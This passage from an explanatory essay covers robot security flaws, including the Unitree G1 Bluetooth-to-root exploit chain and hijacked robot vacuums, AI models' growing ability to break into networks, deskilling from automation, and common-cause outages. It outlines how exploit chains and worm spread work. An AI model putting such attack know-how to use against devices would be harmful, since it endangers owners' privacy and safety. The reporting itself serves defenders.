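The G1 EDU is a version of a humanoid robot made by Unitree, whose robot dogs researchers have jailbroken. In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to gain full control of the computer that moves the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that one attack starts from a nearby network and the other from within Bluetooth range.

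The Bluetooth attack exploited three mistakes. The robot accepted the first setup messages from any device nearby, without pairing. The next step required the robot's own secret key, but Unitree's cloud service gave the key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. The key gave access to the robot's Wi-Fi setup software, where a programming error let the attacker run their own code.

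VulnCheck's security advisory *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* says that firmware up to version 1.5.2 is affected and that an attacker needs no credentials. That is true of the robot itself, but the full attack as Laflamme first demonstrated it also required an account with the manufacturer. The key would have been a reasonable protection, but the cloud service did not keep it from strangers, a flaw that an owner could not have found by inspecting only the robot.

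Laflamme describes the attack as wormable, meaning that a compromised robot could pass it on to another in range. His test with two robots in one room shows that the attack can pass from one to the other, but how far it would spread among many robots is an inference. This was the second such warning in under a year. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* covers the earlier one, about a Bluetooth flaw that Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed in September 2025. The flaw affected two robot dogs and two humanoids, including the G1, and Makris and Finisterre also thought an attack could spread without anyone's help.

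Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. The check blocks the attack as he demonstrated it, but someone who already had a robot's key or an account linked to that robot could still attempt the remaining steps. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) reports that Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that should block those steps too. Laflamme has not checked the new firmware.

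### How one compromise reaches a fleet

Whether a worm spreads depends on R, the number of other robots that each compromised robot takes over. R equals the number of vulnerable robots that come within range multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. After n rounds, the number of newly compromised robots is about Rⁿ, as long as plenty of uncompromised ones remain.

If each infected robot infects an average of two others (R = 2), the tenth round alone adds 1,024 robots. If R is 0.5, the worm soon dies out, and the expected total, including the first robot, is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. A humanoid that stays in one laboratory may never come near another, but warehouse robots that charge side by side come near dozens. The same flaw could therefore be serious in a depot but minor in homes.

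This also means that an update can protect robots that haven't installed it. If R is 1.6 and half the robots install a fix, R falls to 0.8 and the expected total number of infected robots is only five. The worm will still infect some unprotected robots, but it can't spread through the whole fleet.

Through a flaw in a cloud service, an attacker can reach every connected machine from one place, without spreading from robot to robot. This also lowers the cost of attacking each one. If a flaw costs $50,000 to find, that is $5,000 per robot when it works on ten robots, but only 10 cents when it works on 500,000. At 10 cents each, even cheap vacuums could be worth attacking for someone who wants video from inside homes.

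The cloud also makes repairs quicker. SharkNinja's fix covered every vacuum at once, whereas new firmware has to reach each robot separately. Disconnecting robots from the cloud would therefore remove one danger but make other flaws slower to fix. Still, a hospital whose robots all depend on one manufacturer's service risks losing all of them together, which is known as a common-cause failure.

### What a count of flaws can measure

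On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched a public database of disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which includes 255 records specifically about robots:

| Robot records | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open to attack over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
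| Confirmed to have a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| Could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 | 31.8% |

Only eight of the 1,134 records the group assessed described flaws that required an attacker to touch the hardware. Confirmed fixes existed for 90% of the flaws in AI software, compared with about half of those in robots. One likely reason is that a robot in a customer's building is harder to update than a program.

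The group built the database with help from VicOne, the security company behind the robot dog demonstration in Taiwan. VicOne researchers also organise the group's Robotic Hacking Village, according to CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions. VicOne's commercial interest is a reason to treat the 81 safety cases with some caution, since they depend on judgement. It is less of a concern for the database's entries on whether a flaw requires a login.

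A record shows that somebody looked for a flaw, found one and published it, so these figures don't measure how often people attack robots. Researchers tend to study robots they can afford to buy and take apart. A manufacturer with no records may have secure products, or researchers may not have examined them.

The records are also not weighted by the number of machines affected. The Vision 60 advisory assigned three identification numbers to flaws in one specialised robot, while the Shark flaw, which may have affected more than 670,000 vacuums, had none when tokay0 published it. The table therefore does not show that 65.5% of robots are open to attack.

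The figure for fixes is uncertain because some manufacturers may repair flaws without announcing it. Some owners never install the available fixes, and an attacker who has stolen an owner's password can take over a robot that has no flaws listed in the database.

### Confirmed takeovers

The best-documented hostile takeovers of robots in use involved Ecovacs vacuums in American homes in May 2024. A Minnesota man named Swenson heard his vacuum making odd noises and thought it had a glitch. He reset his password and restarted the vacuum, but it soon started moving again and shouted racial slurs at his family, according to heise online's *Vulnerability in Evovacs vacuum robots allows remote control by hackers*.

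On the same day, hackers made another Ecovacs vacuum chase a dog around a home in Los Angeles while they shouted abuse through its speaker. Five days later, hackers used a third vacuum to insult its owners in El Paso until the owners unplugged it, as Tom's Guide's *Hackers hijack Ecovacs robot vacuums to shout racial slurs and chase pets* recounts. Nobody has established who was responsible or how many other vacuums they took over, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

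According to OECD's *Robot Vacuum Hacked to Hurl Racial Slurs* (2025), Ecovacs blamed credential stuffing, which means trying passwords stolen from other websites. If so, the attacker didn't need a flaw in the robot. But a stolen password doesn't easily explain why the vacuum started again after Swenson changed it. The attacker may have used another method, or may have stayed logged in, which would be a weakness in the service.

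Three homes is far fewer than the 1.5 million Shark devices that one researcher saw in a day. The true number of takeovers is probably higher than three, because these intruders made themselves obvious, while one who only watches gives an owner little reason to report anything. Swenson said he was glad the intruders had revealed themselves, since they could have secretly watched his family instead.

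Robots may also have been poor targets for criminals so far. Few people would pay a ransom for a robot vacuum, but a hospital that can't move its blood samples without robots might pay a large one. The security firm IOActive (2026) says its researchers pointed out about nine years ago that criminals could extort money by putting robots out of action. The small number of past cases is therefore weak evidence of what will happen once more organisations depend on these machines.

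### How AI changes the cost of an attack

In February 2026, the owner of a DJI Romo vacuum used the AI coding assistant Claude Code to work out how the vacuum communicated, so that he could drive it with a video game controller. He accidentally gained access to about 7,000 of the vacuums, as Hengesbaugh describes in *Thought for the week*. The flaw exposed live video, microphone audio and maps of homes, according to Tatar's *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Allowed Remote Camera and Data Access* (2026), and DJI has since sent out automatic patches. An attacker could have used the same tool to gain access deliberately.

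IOActive argues that attacking robots no longer requires specialist knowledge of their software and electronics, citing research in which an AI system broke into consumer robots. The firm makes its money from security work, and its claim seems too strong. The DJI owner was himself an AI engineer, and tokay0 had to open up a vacuum and get past its physical protections. But AI clearly reduces the time and knowledge required.

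A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, suggests how far the cost of attacking ordinary computer networks has fallen. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The network was well protected and had no deliberately planted way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

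The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The test involved no robots, but it is relevant to them because robot manufacturers run their cloud services on company networks, and someone who takes over such a network might not need a flaw in the robot. At $168, an attacker could afford to fail many times. In the earlier example, cutting the cost of finding a flaw from $50,000 to $500 would reduce the cost per robot from $5,000 to $50, even with only ten robots to attack.

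Defenders can use the same models. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes work that Anthropic published in December 2026 on logic bugs, which make software do the wrong thing without crashing, so older automated tools struggle to find them. With no hints, Claude found 11 of 21 known historical bugs. It also found new ones, including a flaw in macOS that let any local user take full control, and more than a hundred errors in a part of the Linux kernel that checks whether small programs are safe to run.

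This is promising for robots because the Unitree and Shark cloud flaws were mistakes of this kind. The software worked normally while giving keys to strangers or passing on commands it should have rejected. A manufacturer can give an AI model its complete source code and cloud settings before selling any robots, whereas an outsider often has to reconstruct them from a product.

Attackers have an advantage too, since they need only one flaw that the manufacturer missed. If a product has 20 flaws and a search finds each with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance of finding all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. On average, the search misses two. But an attacker who runs the same model will probably miss many of the same flaws, so a manufacturer that searches first and fixes what it finds has a better than 12% chance of stopping that attacker. The manufacturer loses much of this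 advantage when a stronger model appears, unless it uses that model to search again before attackers do.

Once a flaw is found, defenders also have to install the fix before attackers exploit it. In October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws in the programming language, which runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had found the flaws with the help of OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites amid fears that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

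Five days after the release, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed* (2026). The defenders seem to have done well, though five days is a short time to judge by.

Robot owners would often be in a worse position in such a race than website operators, who can install a fix within hours, at some risk of breaking something, or take the site offline until a fix is ready. SharkNinja took more than four months to make a change that required nothing from its customers, and operators of the Vision 60 had no announced fix to install. AI can shorten the search for flaws to hours, but a robot stays vulnerable until its manufacturer produces a fix and that fix reaches the machine.

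## When dependence on automation becomes over-reliance

Depending on a machine can be reasonable, but it becomes over-reliance when people trust the machine more than its accuracy warrants, or when nobody can do an essential job without it. If a hospital's delivery robots have a flaw, porters may be able to carry the blood samples until the manufacturer fixes it. Without enough porters, the flaw could halt the hospital's laboratory. Studies of pilots, doctors and learners suggest that automation can weaken skills and attention, but there is little evidence from real work, and people will never need some of the skills they lose.

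### Use, dependence and over-reliance

A hospital that could easily go back to porters tomorrow uses its delivery robot without depending on it. The hospital depends on the robot if losing it would noticeably reduce how much work the hospital can do. Over-reliance is more dependence than the system's reliability and the available alternatives justify.

People use "over-reliance" for two separate problems. One is trusting a computer too much, as when a technician accepts an absurd blood result because a computer displayed it. More scepticism would help there. The other is having no alternative when computers fail, as when a laboratory can't test blood while its computers are down. The laboratory would have this problem even if every technician knew exactly how accurate the computers were, so it needs another way to test blood.

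### A working test for critical functions

The test below is a proposal for judging whether an organisation or a whole society relies too much on a system. It is not an established standard. It applies to critical functions, meaning services whose loss soon endangers life, safety or basic supply. Such a function is over-reliant on a system if

f < m and T > W

where f is the output people can achieve without the system, m is the minimum they need, T is the time it takes to restore the system, and W is the time they can wait.

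Suppose a hospital laboratory normally runs 1,000 tests a day and needs to run 400 of them for emergencies. Without its computers, it can run only 150 a day by hand. Doctors can wait six hours for results, but restoring the computers takes ten days. The laboratory is over-reliant on its computers because it can't run enough emergency tests by hand or restore the computers before doctors need the results. It falls short by 250 urgent tests a day, or about 2,500 over the ten days.

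The laboratory could pass the test by raising its manual output to 40% or by restoring its computers within six hours. Cutting the repair time to two days would not be enough, but it would reduce the shortfall to about 500 tests, so the size of the shortfall is worth stating alongside the verdict.

The verdict is only as reliable as the estimates behind it. The restoration time should be based on a bad but plausible failure, because restarting one server takes minutes while rebuilding a whole network after an attack can take weeks. A neighbouring hospital's laboratory counts towards f only if it would keep working through the same failure, and it might not if both hospitals bought their software from the same supplier.

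The test also leaves out how likely a failure is. A laboratory would get the same result whether its computers failed every year or once a century. This weakness matters when deciding how much to spend on a fallback, although past failure rates are a poor guide to attacks.

### Five familiar systems

The verdicts here are rough judgements, not measurements. Modern societies depend on electricity more than on almost anything else, and nothing could replace it across a whole country. A hospital with a working generator and enough fuel still passes the test, but a patient at home whose ventilator has a four-hour battery fails it if power cuts there can last a day. The test therefore works only for a particular function in a particular place, not for electricity in general.

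When the lift breaks down in a four-storey office, most people can take the stairs, but a colleague who uses a wheelchair can't. In a hospital with wards and operating theatres on different floors, a long breakdown of every lift could endanger patients.

Pocket calculators are a clear case of heavy dependence that isn't excessive. Many adults couldn't work out a square root by hand, so for that task f is close to zero. But they can borrow another calculator or use a phone within a minute, and calculators don't share a network whose failure would stop them all at once.

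Dependence on card payments is harder to judge. Most households have enough food for a day or two, so they can wait out a failure of a few hours, but in a longer one they need cash. Even if a shop accepts cash, it may have no change, its customers may not carry any cash, and the cash machines may depend on the same failed network.

Whether a system is over-reliant on satellite timing depends largely on the quality of its backup clocks. Suppose a phone network takes its time from satellites and can tolerate an error of 1.5 microseconds. If its own clocks drift by 0.5 microseconds a day, it can run for three days without a satellite signal, so an afternoon of jamming would do no harm but a week would. Clocks that drift a tenth as fast would keep it running for 30 days, and the network could then depend on satellites just as heavily without being over-reliant on them.

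### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

The laboratory's figure of 15% for work done by hand probably comes from a plan. If the plan assumes that twelve technicians can do the manual work but only four have ever done it, the real figure is about 5%, or lower if the laboratory no longer stocks the supplies. Nobody would notice the difference on an ordinary day, because the computers do the work.

Good results with a system can also make people look more capable than they are without it. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's performance with AI systematically overestimated how well they later did alone. Those who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who hadn't. Participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may only reflect weaker solvers asking more often. Even so, everyday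 output with a system is the wrong measure of how well staff would work without it.

### Automation bias

The laboratory also relies on its technicians to notice wrong results while the computers are running. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, even when the suggestion is wrong. It can lead a technician to act on a false result, or to overlook a problem because the computer raised no alarm.

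Evidence that people trust a system too much doesn't show that they would be better off without it. Suppose software classifies 1,000 samples and gets 50 wrong, while a technician working alone would get 100 wrong. An attentive technician who checks the software catches 40 of its mistakes, which leaves 10. A complacent one catches only five, which leaves 45. If neither technician overrules a correct answer, the complacent one misses 35 errors that the attentive one would catch, but still ends up with 55 fewer errors than a technician working alone.

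If an attacker tampers with the software so that it gets 500 samples wrong, and each technician catches the same share of mistakes as before, the attentive one leaves 100 errors and the complacent one leaves 450. The complacent technician would now make far fewer errors without the software.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which deals mainly with industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, gives the classic explanation of why people struggle to supervise machines. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. People then have to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both jobs harder.

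Taking over from an automated system requires skill at the controls, which fades without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with few adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, so the process swings back and forth. This makes it hard to tell a fault in the plant from a clumsy adjustment. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to step in, so the job requires more skill than normal operation.

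The operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to respond to a sudden failure doesn't have that time.

After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person monitoring an automated system can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

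The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. This lack of practice may also take a generation to become a problem. The first people to supervise automated plants had learned by running them manually, and Bainbridge warned that their successors would not have that experience.

Machines that can stop safely are an exception. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, Bainbridge recommends making it automatic. A delivery robot can usually stop in a corridor and wait, but an aircraft has to keep flying. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) later applied Bainbridge's argument to a society that depends heavily on complex technology. A society is more like the aircraft, because it can't stop its hospitals and water supply while the computers are repaired.

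Bainbridge's paper is mostly reasoning, supported by earlier experiments. It makes a good case that skills and attention will decline, but it doesn't measure how much they decline or how often this leads to accidents.

### Pilots

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator. The pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience, flew with full automation, with partial automation, and by hand. The researchers also had them navigate without the flight computer and secretly disabled the warnings of failed instruments.

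The pilots could still handle the controls well, even though only two of the 16 said they ever practised with all the aids turned off. Their navigation was worse. Without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. When they flew an arrival by hand along a route that the computer was still tracking, they missed 5 of 48, by an average of 732 feet. An error of more than 4,000 feet suggests that a pilot forgot or misunderstood a step rather than handled the controls poorly. The pilots also had trouble recognising failed instruments.

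An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more during automated flight tended to do worse on navigation and fault-finding. This fits Bainbridge's argument that people lose track of a task when a machine does it, though the link is tentative with so few pilots.

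None of the 16 pilots practised navigating by ground radio beacons without the flight computer, although IATA recommends such beacons as one backup against satellite interference. A crew that hasn't used them for years may be slow or make mistakes, especially while false alarms are sounding.

Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost or prove that automation was the cause. *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) provides better evidence on that point. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make few flights a month and use automation heavily, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience.

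This can be consistent with the finding that handling skills had survived, because the two studies measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only sizeable errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an altitude. Haslbeck and Hoermann measured average deviation from the approach path, which can increase without the pilot making a dangerous mistake.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that some pilots avoid manual flying because they fear their airline's flight-data monitoring will flag their errors. If so, a system meant to improve safety is discouraging pilots from practicing the skills they need when automation fails.

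### Endoscopists

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

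The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

However, something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took.

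The fall was also uneven. The five female endoscopists' detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, a decline that could be due to chance. If the five women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about 2 points instead of 6. A result that depends so much on five people may not hold elsewhere. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, so the doctors probably missed mostly less dangerous growths.

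*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian study with a different design. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often an examination found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 mm across. The Polish figures below are for adenomas of any size, so the two countries' detection rates aren't directly comparable.

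| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after it stopped using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary, because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others. But the trial doesn't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval extends down to a final rate of about 23%, which would be nearly as large a fall as in Poland.

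A Japanese study comes closer to the Polish conditions because one hospital used AI in half its examination rooms but not in the others. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, analysed 4,712 patients over three years and found no decline in detection without AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may have improved with experience over that time, which could hide a decline.

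A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. That study's results justify a randomised trial, but they are too weak to show that AI makes doctors worse. Doctors may also find more growths with AI than they did before it arrived. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that an AI device raised detection for doctors of all skill levels in a US study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

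### Learners

The pilots and endoscopists had learned their skills before they relied on automation. People who use AI from the start may never acquire the skill, like Bainbridge's later generations of operators.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how using AI affects people's later unaided work on fraction problems. In their second experiment, they analysed 585 American adults randomly assigned to two groups. One group worked through 11 problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar, and the other worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 71% of them and the other group solved 77%.

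The researchers' first experiment found a much bigger gap, 57% against 74%, but it was probably misleading because they excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. Weak solvers with AI could pass that threshold by asking it for the answers. The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone before the AI was available.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these participants later solved 65% of the problems without AI. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the group that never had AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the difference may partly reflect motivation, although the groups had done about equally well at the start.

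The session took about 15 minutes, participants got no reward for correct answers, and the final problems came immediately after the AI users lost access to it. People without AI had also just solved 11 problems themselves, so they may have been better warmed up. The experiment is good evidence that getting answers from AI can displace practice, but not that anyone suffered a lasting loss.

Longer studies suggest that using AI can either harm or help later unaided performance. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students. Those who could use GPT-4 did 48% better in mathematics practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. An experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people instead found that access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average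 student from the 50th to about the 61st percentile. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), most of this gain lasted at least a week. It was concentrated among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

### When a lost skill matters

Losing a skill matters only if someone will need it. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who put less effort into spotting growths may put more into other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They compare this shift to the use of calculators and autopilots, and say it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues accept that their study can only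 suggest hypotheses.

A commentator quoted in The Hospitalist accepts that society has mostly benefited from machines that took over small skills, but warns that no earlier machine could de-skill "our attention, our creativity, and our reason." The warning is too broad to test, but people need attention and judgement to notice when a machine is wrong, and they can't rely entirely on the machine to catch its own errors.

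Even a badly faded skill may matter little if the automation rarely fails. Suppose pilots flying by hand make a serious error on one flight in 1,000. With automation, they have to take over on only one flight in 100,000, but are so out of practice that they fail half the time. Serious errors then occur on one flight in 200,000, so flying with automation is 200 times safer.

This advantage disappears if someone can cause the failures. If an attacker forces pilots to take over on one flight in 100 along a route, serious errors occur on one flight in 200 there, five times the rate for pilots who had always flown by hand. These numbers are invented, but they show why a peacetime safety record may not justify letting a skill decline where attacks are likely.

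The time available to recover also matters. If a hospital's AI for colonoscopies fails, doctors can postpone most of the examinations or carry on without it. Even if the Polish result is entirely due to AI, they would still find adenomas about 79% as often as before. This loss of skill would do more harm at a centre that regularly works without AI, because it would affect patients even when nothing had failed. An airline crew that loses its navigation computer can't postpone the flight, so the pilots need to be able to navigate without it within minutes.

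## What happens when critical services lose their digital systems

When one hospital loses its computers, a neighbouring hospital can usually take some of its patients, unless the same failure has stopped both. Most of the largest recent losses of digital systems came from faulty software, badly matched equipment and criminals who broke into ordinary computer networks. None of the major cases began with someone deceiving an AI model. People who could work manually or get help from a nearby service that was still running often kept a basic service going, but the best study of ransomware in hospitals still found that more patients died.

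### Common-cause failure

If each of ten hospitals loses its computers on 1% of days, and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which in practice means never. If all ten instead use one supplier's cloud service, and that service fails on 0.1% of days, they all fail together on about one day in 1,000. Such common-cause failures can come from a shared component, supplier or flaw.

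Real hospitals fall somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers often use a number β for the share of each hospital's failures that come from a shared cause. The chance that all the hospitals fail together is roughly β times the ordinary failure rate p. If p is 1% and β is 5%, this is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one day in 2,000. Shared causes account for practically every day on which all ten hospitals are down, even though 95% of failures are independent. Adding an eleventh hospital would hardly reduce the risk unless it was not exposed to the shared cause.

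Some shared causes of failure are easy to find. If one fibre line carries all of a hospital's data, a wiring diagram will show that the line is a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops the whole system. A software monoculture, in which many machines run the same program, is harder to notice. Ten hospitals may have separate buildings, staff and generators, and no connection to one another, but a flaw in a security program they share can still stop all ten.

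### One strong supplier or many weak ones

The shared supplier in this example is more reliable on average. Ten independent hospitals lose about 36 hospital-days a year in total, while ten that share the supplier lose fewer than four. A lower failure rate is plausible because a large company can pay for a round-the-clock security team and a small hospital usually can't.

The drawback is that when the shared supplier fails, all ten hospitals close at once. Suppose the hospitals that stay open can take in the patients of up to two closed ones. If failures are independent, three or more hospitals close on the same day only about once in 24 years, and usually only one hospital's patients are left without care. With the shared supplier, all ten close about once every three years, leaving none open to take patients. Over the long run, the shared supplier causes a tenth as many closures but leaves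 more than 80 times as many patients without care.

Relying on one strong supplier therefore makes sense for a service such as payroll, where ten late payments at once do little more harm than ten spread over a year, but it makes less sense for emergency care. The 0.1% figure may also be too optimistic, because attackers have more reason to target a supplier that serves ten hospitals than any one of those hospitals.

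### Cascades

Failures can also spread between systems that have no flaw in common. In a cascade, each failure puts more load on the systems still working. If ten computers share a network's traffic and each runs at 85% of its capacity, losing one pushes the others to 94%. If a second fails, the remaining eight would have to run at 106%, so they fail too. Had each computer been running at 70%, the network could have lost three and kept going, though that spare capacity would look like waste on an ordinary day.

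A digital failure at one company can halt others whose own computers still work. A parts supplier, for example, has to stop production if its main customer can't place orders.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-known monoculture failure of recent years began on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file for its security software, which runs deep inside Windows to detect intruders. The software expected 21 values and received 20, so it tried to read memory it should not have accessed, and Windows crashed.

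CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes, but computers that had already loaded it often crashed again at each restart, before they could download the correction. Technicians had to delete the file by hand on many of these machines. At 15 minutes per computer, 200 technicians would need 50 hours of continuous work to repair 40,000 computers. CrowdStrike needed about ten days to get 99% of the affected machines back online.

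Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, less than 1% of the total. The damage was disproportionate because CrowdStrike's customers included many airlines, banks and hospitals. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Hospitals postponed operations, many GP surgeries in England went back to paper because they couldn't open patients' records, and some airline staff wrote boarding passes by hand.

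CrowdStrike's customers may still have been better off with its software than without it. The software presumably stopped many intrusions that would have closed one organisation at a time, though nobody can measure how many outages it prevented.

### The outages of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the country from about 3:30 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds flooded the network that carries radar data and radio calls to air traffic controllers. This disrupted 17 of the 22 centres that manage flights between airports. The excess traffic came from two places, a radar site in Texas and a radio site in Arkansas where the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network recovered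 when L3Harris blocked both sites.

The ground stop was the longest nationwide halt since September 2001, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a switch from copper wire to fibre. The router's manufacturer says the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer." The head of the FAA gave Congress a slightly different account, saying the trouble began when a new router was connected to a flawed fibre line (Associated Press, *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*, 2026).

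These explanations can all be true, because a router may work exactly as configured and still cause problems when connected to older equipment or a bad line. They differ mainly in who was at fault. The US transportation secretary also faulted L3Harris for taking too long to find the source. The criticism seems fair, since blocking two sites ended the flood, though tracing a fault across a national network is much harder than it looks afterwards.

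Controllers still had some radio frequencies and radar feeds, and all the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Medical, police and military flights continued. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* calls the halt a precaution. Grounding aircraft is a safe state for a country's air traffic, much as a controlled stop is for a robot. The losses were mostly time and money. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, although the FAA notes that the halt did not directly cause all of them.

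Several other large systems failed within about a week. A Microsoft outage interrupted email and other office services worldwide, JPMorgan Chase had trouble with online banking, and United Airlines delayed departures after a failure of its own, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026). Microsoft partly blamed a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026) lists the causes across the affected organisations as an old fix, a router installation, a software bug and a disaster recovery test. These causes are all routine, and the disaster recovery test was meant to prepare for such failures.

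The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication of a link among the outages or of an attack, the Associated Press reports. Such a cluster can happen by chance. If large outages occur independently, about once a week on average, a week with five or more would occur roughly every five years. Journalists are also more likely to report a bank's software bug in a week when all flights have stopped.

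AI may still contribute indirectly to such failures, because organisations that rush to repair the flaws that AI tools find can break something else. Goldstein, a former chief information officer of Chicago, used to wait to see whether a repair caused trouble at other organisations before applying it. He thinks this is no longer safe, because attackers now exploit new flaws within days, as with PHP. He notes that Microsoft recently fixed nearly 1,100 flaws in one month. If each repair independently had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a serious outage, the chance of at least one such outage would be about 10% for 100 repairs and about 67% for 1,100.

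The halt to flights followed the installation of a router, though, so the race to repair flaws doesn't explain it. Microsoft's defect had also been in place for months.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for an answer. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that this worked for the first few hours, until about 5 p.m., when requests began to far exceed their usual number. Some cars then waited at dark intersections.

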